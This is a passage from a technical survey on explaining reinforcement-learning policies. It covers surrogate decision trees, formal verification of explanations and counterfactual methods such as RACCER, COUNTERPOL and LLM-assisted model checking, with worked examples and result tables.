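If no such state exists for any leaf or any $b$, the tree and the network choose the same action everywhere. The 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves and three actions, so checking it against a network with the same inputs would take 770 queries. Most surrogates would fail this test for at least one leaf, because the boundaries of a tree's regions rarely match the network's decision boundaries exactly.

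The test would still be useful, because each leaf that passes is correct throughout its region, which a fidelity score can't show. A safety proof needs agreement only in the states the tree can reach. The boxes VESPA computes contain all of these states, so one could run the queries on those boxes alone.

The equivalence proofs described earlier don't extend to a whole policy. Somani's proof covers a small ReLU network on a bounded set of inputs, and the proofs by Hadad and colleagues cover only a small region around each image.

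Continuous actions call for a certified error bound, a proof that the surrogate's action is never more than $\varepsilon$ from the network's. One can then treat the difference as an unknown disturbance and prove that the surrogate is safe under any disturbance of that size. Suppose a position changes by $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$, the surrogate's action is $-0.5x_t$, and the network's action is within 0.1 of it whenever $|x_t|\le1$. Under the network, we then have

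$$|x_{t+1}|\le0.5\,|x_t|+0.1.$$

If the position starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.6 of zero after one step and eventually within about 0.2. The surrogate's rule halves the distance to zero at each step, so earlier errors shrink as new ones are added, and the bound doesn't grow with episode length as the horizon-times-disagreement bound does. In a system that doubled the distance instead, the same error of 0.1 would soon carry the position outside the region where the bound holds.

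Another option is a simpler model that returns a range instead of a single value. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) builds such a model by merging units of a network that behave alike on the inputs of interest. Each output of the smaller network is a range that always contains the original network's output. If the lowest possible score for one class is above the highest for every other class, the original network must choose that class.

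Their example is a network with three inputs that assigns $(0,1,1)$ to class 2. They ask which inputs must be held fixed for the class to stay the same however the others vary between 0 and 1.

| Inputs held fixed | Model | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | proved |
| 2 and 3 | three units merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | proved |
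| 3 | three units merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | inconclusive |
| 3 | two units merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | proved |

This arithmetic is simplified, and the full method adds error terms so that the intervals always contain the original network's scores. Merging units widens the intervals. When they overlap, the algorithm takes a counterexample from the smaller network and tests it on the original. If the counterexample doesn't change the original's class, the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries the proof again.

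Unlike a fidelity score, this containment means that a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original. But the smaller network is no easier to read than the original, and it is valid only for inputs around one example. A tree could offer the same kind of guarantee if its leaves returned sets of actions, such as "left or stay". To certify a leaf, a solver would prove that the network never chooses an action outside the leaf's set. A safety proof would have to hold for every action the leaf allows. Such a tree would be reliable everywhere, but leaves that allow many actions would give little information about the network.

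### Proved explanations of the network itself

Researchers can also skip the surrogate and prove an explanation of the network directly. In the three-input example, input 3 is a sufficient explanation because fixing it determines the class. For a policy, a set $S$ of readings is sufficient in state $s$ if $\pi^*(\tilde s)=\pi^*(s)$ for every state $\tilde s$ that has the same values as $s$ in $S$ and differs from $s$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each other reading. In cart-pole, a verifier might prove that the network pushes right in a given state and still does so if the cart's position and velocity each change by up to 0.1. The pole's angle and angular velocity would then be sufficient in that state.

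The standard search starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time, leaving a feature free if the verifier can prove that the answer still can't change. This takes one query per feature, which is slow for images. On road signs, Bassan and colleagues cut the average time per image from about 6.5 hours to 2.8 hours with the merged networks.

Anchors and SIS are two popular explanation methods that test sufficiency by sampling. At most 25% of the explanations checked were sufficient on any of the three image sets, and none were for SIS on CIFAR-10. In the other cases, some permitted change to the "unimportant" pixels changes the class, though such a change may seldom occur in practice.

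Verifying larger networks often exceeds the time limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) therefore sorts features into three groups: those that provably can't change the answer, those for which the verifier found a change that alters it, and those that remain undecided. The usual method keeps undecided features fixed in later queries, while the new one lets them vary, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the answer. In an example with nine medical measurements, the usual method returned features 6, 7 and 9 without distinguishing between them. The new one found answer-altering changes involving 6, 8 and 9 and left only 7 undecided.

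They tested this on image classifiers with up to 17.2 million parameters, giving the verifier 60 seconds per query.

| Network and images | Non-linear units | Pixels that can change the answer | Undecided pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, MNIST | about 25,000 | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| Smaller, CIFAR-10 | about 25,000 | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| Larger, MNIST | about 230,000 | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
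| Larger, CIFAR-10 | about 230,000 | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

The larger network has more than 100 times as many units as the main layers of the racing network that Verma and colleagues considered out of reach in 2018, but the two problems aren't equally hard. Near a single image, many ReLUs stay active or stay inactive, so the verifier doesn't have to check both cases for them. Over the full range of a car's sensors, far more could switch. De Palma and colleagues also used networks trained specifically to make robustness provable, and their results for the larger network are averages over only three images. Even then, the explanation for a handwritten digit includes 457 of its 784 pixels, which is a lot for a reader to interpret.

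A safety engineer may care about one mistake more than others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that might mistake a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign. Its method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between these two classes. It then searches for the largest set of top-ranked pixels for which it can prove that changing them all by $\epsilon$ won't bring the 60 km/h score up to the stop score. In the paper's 16-feature example, the proof fails for the top 16 and the top 8 but succeeds for the top 4, and the search ends at 5. The search halves the range at each step, so it takes about $\log_2 n$ queries for $n$ features.

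The guarantee covers only changes to the selected pixels and rules out only the named class, so the prediction could still change to a third class. For a policy, the corresponding claim would be that a small error in certain readings can't make the network score "accelerate" above "brake".

Proofs can also replace the estimates in SHAP. With $n$ features, an exact Shapley value averages over $2^{n-1}$ groups of the other features. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing them all by using a verifier to bound a feature's contribution across many groups at once. If the bounds are too loose, the method splits the groups by whether they contain some other feature.

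Suppose a feature contributes between −1 and 5 across all groups, so its Shapley value also lies in that range. Among the groups that contain a second feature, the contribution is between 3 and 5, and among those that don't, it is between −1 and 1. Each half carries half of the total weight, so the Shapley value must lie between $(3-1)/2=1$ and $(5+1)/2=3$. In general, if the splits so far have fixed $s$ features and $r$ of them are in the group, the weight of that branch is

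$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

Further splits eventually give the exact Shapley value. A linear model needs no splits, but for other networks the number can grow exponentially with the number of features. Proved values would remove the estimation error from methods such as SILVER, which uses estimated Shapley vectors to choose the states it fits a surrogate to. The surrogate could still disagree with the network.

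### Are trees easier to verify?

Part of the case for trees comes from a comparison by Bastani and colleagues, who measured robustness at five states in Pong. Robustness is the largest distance by which a state can change without changing the action. Each calculation took less than 2.9 seconds for the 769-node tree. For a neural network, Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four of the states and timed out after one hour at the fifth.

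But the researchers trained this network separately from the tree's teacher. The network receives the same named quantities as the tree, while the teacher takes images as input. They also used different methods for the two models. For the tree, they solved a small linear problem for each leaf, while for the network they ran a general-purpose tool from 2017 several times to narrow down the distance. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tool.

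In a cleaner comparison between two trees, the one from DAgger was about ten times as large as VIPER's and took about 13 times as long to verify (36 to 40 seconds). Verification time thus grew roughly in line with tree size. A tree that needs a vast number of leaves to match a network, as when a decision boundary depends on many variables, could lose its speed advantage.

Proofs about whole episodes are harder for trees too. A tree with 128 leaves can cut one box into up to 128 pieces, so three steps could produce about two million. The actual number is much lower because a small box overlaps few leaves and VESPA discards boxes that lie inside others with the same action. Even so, VESPA's verifier usually ran out of memory on cart-pole, which has only four state variables.

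The verification method can affect how much is proved about a policy as much as the type of model does. On MountainCar, VESPA's proofs cover all the starting positions. König and colleagues cite two earlier sets of proofs for the task, one for trees and one for neural networks, that cover only 15% to 30% of those positions.

The annual competition for neural network verifiers shows what a fairer comparison would involve. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered tools for 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The organisers used standard formats for the networks and properties, ran every tool on hardware of equal cost, and made the teams choose their settings before the final test problems became public. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar set-up for the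 latest contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The competition compares network verifiers with each other, so its results don't show how verifying trees compares with verifying networks. A direct test would take a tree and a network with similar returns on the same task, and run the best available verification tool for each with the same property, domain, hardware and time limit.

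## Combining surrogates with counterfactual methods

People who want to understand one decision often ask for a comparison: why did the agent push right instead of left? A counterfactual answers by changing one thing and working out what follows. Suppose a cart-pole network pushes right and drops the pole a second later. There are three things to change:

- **The state.** Which similar state would have made the network push left?
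- **The action.** What would have happened if the cart had gone left at that step?
- **The policy.** What is the smallest change to the network's choices that would keep the pole up?

The question about the state concerns only the network. The questions about the action and, usually, the policy also depend on how the cart and pole move. According to Dong, Zhang and Feng's *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gajcin and Dusparic's 2024 review also covers questions about changes to the agent's goal, such as what it would do if it preferred a different objective.

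### The nearest state with a different action

For a state $s$, the nearest counterfactual state solves

$$\min_{x\in X}\ \mathrm{dist}(x,s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi^*(x)\ne\pi^*(s).$$

$X$ is the set of states that the explanation may use, such as those that are physically possible. The distance has to put features with different units on one scale. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) divides the difference in each feature by that feature's range. With continuous actions, one also has to specify how different the new action must be.

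For a decision tree, the problem is easy. Each leaf covers a box of states, and the nearest point of a box is the one where each reading has moved just far enough to get inside. A program can do this for every leaf with a different action and keep the closest point. For a network, the problem is as hard as verification, so it is tempting to solve it on a surrogate. (SILVER's boundary points also lie near a switch between actions, but SILVER doesn't look for the one nearest to a given state.)

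### When the tree's answer is false of the network

Suppose a robot's network receives its speed and the gap to the obstacle ahead, both scaled from 0 to 1, and brakes when the speed exceeds the gap. The surrogate is a one-test decision tree that brakes when the speed is above 0.5. If states are spread evenly, its fidelity is 75%. In both states below, neither the tree nor the network brakes.

| Speed and gap | Tree's nearest change | Network's action there | Network's own nearest change |
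|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | speed just above 0.5 (distance 0.10) | keeps going | both near 0.6 (distance 0.28) |
| 0.1 and 0.15 | speed just above 0.5 (distance 0.40) | brakes | both near 0.125 (distance 0.04) |

A reader of the tree would wrongly conclude that the robot in the top row would have braked at a slightly higher speed. With a gap of 0.8, the network brakes only above a speed of 0.8. The tree's counterfactual in the bottom row is true, but it makes the margin look wide when there is almost none.

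Higher fidelity doesn't remove the problem. The 50-leaf staircase described earlier approximates this kind of diagonal with 99% fidelity. But in the 88% of states where speed and gap differ by more than 0.06, the nearest point where the tree's action changes is the corner of a step, and at every such corner the network's action is still the same. A search for the nearest change tends to find these errors because they bring the tree's boundary closer to the starting state.

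The errors here are small, since the network changes its action only 0.014 further on. But a surrogate with 99% fidelity could have a single leaf that is badly wrong, and the search could return that leaf for many nearby states.

### Querying the network at the proposed state

The simplest remedy is to run the network at each state the surrogate proposes. If the network's action stays the same, the counterfactual is false and researchers can discard it. They can also add the state to the training data with the network's label. In the example, the labelled state "speed 0.51, gap 0.8, keep going" contradicts the one-test tree, and a new tree could fit it by also testing the gap. Unlike DAgger, which collects the states the surrogate reaches when it acts, this method collects states close to where the surrogate switches actions. These states may be rare in ordinary episodes.

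The query doesn't show whether a counterfactual is the nearest one. In the bottom row of the table, the network brakes at a speed of 0.51, so the tree passes the test, but a change about a tenth as large would also have made the network brake.

Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, use a tree and a network in this way. Their surrogates are trees with linear formulas in the leaves, fitted to one network that balances a pendulum and another that docks a ship. The docking network receives eight readings and controls three thrusters. Their method has three steps:

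1. Order the leaves by how many branching points separate them from the current one.
2. In each of the closest leaves, search for a state that is similar to the current one but gives a very different action, preferably by changing few readings.
3. Run the network at that state and report its action.

Over 250 states, an explanation took 0.21 seconds on average for the pendulum and 0.036 seconds for the ship. The network would always take the reported action in the reported state, because the method gets the action from the network. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that better counterfactuals may exist. One reason is that the method's ordering treats two touching regions as far apart when they lie on either side of the tree's top threshold.

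Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, also use the target models' answers to correct the surrogate. They want a counterfactual that holds for several models at once. A generator changes values in a record, such as a person's age and working hours, until the surrogate puts the record in the desired class. The researchers then query the target models at the generated records and adjust the surrogate to match them only there. The surrogate also learns to distinguish real records from random ones, which steers the generator away from unusual records, where the models tend to disagree.

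They tested this on seven kinds of classifier. The table shows the average share of counterfactuals that were valid for the classifiers.

| Data | Full method | Without correcting the surrogate | Without avoiding unusual records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 90.1% | 76.7% | 81.5% |
| Blood | 66.2% | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 72.9% | 69.8% | 64.2% |
| HELOC (credit) | 75.7% | 73.4% | 71.8% |

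The correction helped a lot on two datasets. On the other two, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Even with the correction, between a tenth and a third of the claims were false, so researchers would still have to check each one.

These are classifiers with at most 23 inputs, and nobody has shown that the method works for policies. A counterfactual that holds for seven models is also useful to someone who wants advice that will still apply if the model changes, but it reveals little about how any one of those models differs from the others.

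### Nearest counterfactuals and robustness proofs

Mohammadi and colleagues also write the search as a yes-or-no question, which for a policy becomes

$$\exists x\in X:\ \mathrm{dist}(x,s)\le\delta\ \text{ and }\ \pi^*(x)\ne\pi^*(s)\,?$$

If a search finds such a state, the action can change within distance $\delta$, but only a solver's proof that none exists guarantees that the action stays the same within $\delta$ everywhere in $X$. The distance to the nearest counterfactual is the robustness that Bastani and colleagues measured in Pong.

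An exact method narrows this distance from both sides. Mohammadi and colleagues start with a small $\delta$, double it until a counterfactual appears, and then repeatedly halve the remaining interval. For the robot at speed 0.4 and gap 0.8, starting from 0.05, this would go as follows:

| $\delta$ | Result for the network | What follows about the nearest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | proved that none exists | further than 0.2 |
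| 0.4 | found | between 0.2 and 0.4 |
| 0.3 | found | between 0.2 and 0.3 |
| 0.25 | proved that none exists | between 0.25 and 0.3 |

A search without proofs gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. Mohammadi and colleagues compared their exact method with DiCE, which follows the network's gradients towards a different prediction. On one dataset, DiCE found no counterfactual for 2 of 500 people, although counterfactuals existed for both. Those it did find were generally further away than the nearest ones, so anyone who used their distance as a safety margin would overestimate the margin.

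A proof about the surrogate doesn't help either, because it may not hold for the network. At speed 0.1 and gap 0.15, it is easy to prove that the tree's action can't change within 0.39 of that state, but the network's action changes within 0.04.

A surrogate can still speed up the proof that no closer counterfactual exists. Once a query to the network confirms the tree's counterfactual at distance 0.40, a solver only has to search within that distance. If the tree is poor, the search takes longer, but its result is still correct because the query and the solver both test the network itself.

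The main objection to exact search is that it's slow. An earlier exact method might never finish on a network with only 20 hidden units. Mohammadi and colleagues' method is faster because it searches close to one state, where many ReLUs can't switch on or off, as in the proofs about single images. They tested it on inputs with up to 51 numbers. On larger networks, numerical errors in the solver sometimes made it miss counterfactuals or return ones that were too far away, so its theoretical guarantee doesn't always hold in practice.

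Another objection is that many states may be equally near. A robot midway between two obstacles might turn if either were slightly closer, and reporting only one change would hide the other. Mohammadi and colleagues can require each new counterfactual to differ from the earlier ones by a minimum distance, though each addition slows the search. The proof doesn't have this problem, since there is only one nearest distance, however many states lie at it.

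### States that can't occur

A counterfactual may describe an impossible state. The pendulum network of Gjærum and colleagues receives the horizontal and vertical position of the pendulum's tip, which always lies on a circle. Changing only one of these coordinates almost always stretches or shortens the pendulum. Gjærum and colleagues solved this by fitting the tree to the angle instead. They could also have constrained the search with the equation of the circle. Neither remedy is easy to apply to the ship, because its readings depend on one another in more complicated ways, some of them unknown.

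A state can be possible but unreachable from the current one. RACCER, a method by Gajcin and Dusparic, therefore searches only the states that the agent can reach by acting, and keeps those where the policy takes a different action. Among these, it ranks states higher if they are few actions away, if the policy is likely to reach them, and if the actions leading to them work reliably despite chance events.

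*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares three versions of RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which trains a generative network on recorded states to turn a state where the policy takes one action into a realistic state where it takes another. The policy receives 38 readings and moves bikes between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. The comparison uses the 100 decisions where the best and worst actions differed most.

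| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the new state | generated | possible futures | possible futures | a changed past |
| Training beforehand | 14 to 16 hours | none | none | none |
| Time per explanation | under 1 ms | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Readings changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

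All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the decisions. GANterfactual-RL is fast enough to use while the system runs, but nearly one in five of its states broke a basic rule, for example by having more bikes at a station than it has room for. RACCER avoids this because its states come from the simulator, but the simulator must be able to restart from any point.

Even the best of these explanations is hard to take in, because it changes 31% of the 38 readings, or about 12, at once. Gajcin and colleagues also counted any different action as a success, so moving five bikes instead of four would qualify. They didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone.

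Restricting the search to reachable states isn't always desirable. An impossible state can still reveal how the network uses a sensor reading, and a faulty sensor may report states that could never occur. But an explanation that uses impossible states should label them as such.

### What a different action would have led to

Dong and colleagues look for a sequence of continuous actions that would have earned more reward than the recorded one while staying close to it. They measure the difference between the recorded actions $a_i$ and the new actions $a'_i$ by

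$$D=\sum_i\frac{|a_i-a'_i|}{|a_i|+\delta},$$

where a small $\delta$ avoids division by zero. Raising an insulin dose from 0.03 to 0.04 units therefore adds about a third to $D$. They train a new policy to maximise the reward minus $\lambda D$, where a larger $\lambda$ keeps the actions closer to the original ones. Users can also fix the actions in certain states, for example to respect a doctor's prescription.

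In one simulated hour of insulin treatment, the recorded doses earned a reward of 12.8 and the counterfactual doses 13.7. In LunarLander, the method found a better sequence for 81% of the test recordings, compared with 61% for a baseline. When the strength of gravity varied, the figures were 82% and 50%.

The baseline was the original policy, run again from the same state. It earned a higher reward than its own recording in at least half the cases, so a higher reward doesn't show that the new policy made better choices. The recordings covered only 20 steps, or one hour. Insulin keeps working for longer than that, so a dose that looks better within the hour could cause harm later.

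A deeper problem is that when outcomes depend on chance, data alone may not show what would have happened under a different action. Suppose a drone goes left and crashes, and gusts make either route fail half the time. If a gust endangers both routes, the drone would also have crashed going right, but if each gust endangers only one route, it wouldn't have. The crash rate for each route is the same in both cases, so no number of flights could show which is true. To say what would have happened, one has to assume a causal model, meaning a description of how the same chance events would have affected the outcome of the action not taken.

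*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) responds to this objection by computing bounds that hold for every causal model compatible with the known probabilities. Suppose the right-hand route is safe 90% of the time and the left-hand one 50%. Then in at least 40% of all cases, the right-hand route is safe and the left-hand one isn't. The left-hand route fails in 50% of cases, so after a crash there, the probability that going right would have been safe is between 80% and 100%. In the original example, where both routes are safe 50% of the time, the same reasoning gives uninformative bounds of 0% and 100%.

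*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses such bounds to look for the fewest action changes that would have improved a run that earned too little. The changes must be guaranteed to raise the expected reward to a chosen threshold, even under the least favourable probabilities within the bounds. Because the method bounds each probability separately, the bounds also allow combinations that no single causal model could produce, so it may recommend more changes than necessary.

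Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that as an imagined run moves away from the recorded one, the recording may stop influencing it. The result is then an ordinary simulation instead of an account of what would have happened in the recorded case. They construct counterfactuals that the recording continues to influence. This rules out some of the best policies, but near-optimal ones remained in their experiments.

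### The smallest change to the policy

COUNTERPOL, a 2023 method by Deshmukh and colleagues, looks for the smallest change that would give a policy a chosen return. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give its objective as

$$\min_{\pi}\ \bigl|J^{\pi}-R_{\text{target}}\bigr|+k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi).$$

$J^\pi$ is the expected return of the new policy $\pi$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the action probabilities of $\pi$ differ from the network's. A larger $k$ keeps the two policies closer. The differences between them show which choices matter most for the return.

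Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the return with a measure of a particular behaviour. For a simulated car on a highway, they picked six situations in which a lane change or acceleration led to a crash within two steps. Their measure is the average probability that the policy takes the dangerous action. Computing it only requires running the network on those six inputs, so the search would no longer need a simulator or a causal model. They haven't implemented this version. The method could easily mislead, because the smallest change that lowers the measure may leave the car just as dangerous outside those six situations.

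The search can also have several equally small solutions, and which one it finds may depend on the starting point. Running it several times and reporting only the changes common to all solutions would be more reliable. The result is also a second network that is as hard to interpret as the first. A tree fitted to the states where the two networks differ could summarise the change, but it would need the same checks as any other surrogate.

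If the task has a finite model, researchers can verify the changed policy. *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) extends counterfactuals from single decisions to whole strategies. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes this method as computing the smallest changes to a strategy that make it reach desirable states with high probability.

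Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, combine model checking with suggestions from a language model. Their robot cleans rooms under the control of a network with four layers of 512 units. The method works as follows:

1. Build a model of all the states that the robot can reach under the network, and compute the exact probability of a violation, such as running out of energy.
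2. Find every state in which the network's action leads directly to a violation.
3. Describe each of these to the language model, GPT-4 Turbo, and ask what went wrong and which action would be better.
4. Force the policy to take the suggested actions, rebuild the model and compute the probability again.

| Violation | Original network | Network's second choice | Language model, plain description | Language model, formal code |
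|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of energy | 60.3% | 66.0% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Wrong charging | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Wrong room change | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong idling | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |

The suggestions don't have to be reliable, because the model checker calculates their effect afterwards. For example, it showed that taking the network's second choice made running out of energy more likely, and that suggestions based on the formal code made wrong idling more likely. The explanations aren't checked this way. Gross and Spieker read the first 44 explanations for running out of energy and judged about three quarters of them correct. The suggestions also depended heavily on wording. With a description written specifically for the energy problem, they lowered the probability of running out of energy to 26.5%.

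The calculated probabilities apply to the network together with its forced actions and are exact only for the modelled environment. Gross and Spieker don't report how the changes affected the robot's reward. The method can only repair mistakes one step before a violation, which may be too late for a robot that should have recharged much earlier. It also has to list every reachable state, so it suits small tasks with discrete states. *COOL-MC* (2026) verifies and explains policies for one such task, managing stocks of blood platelets.
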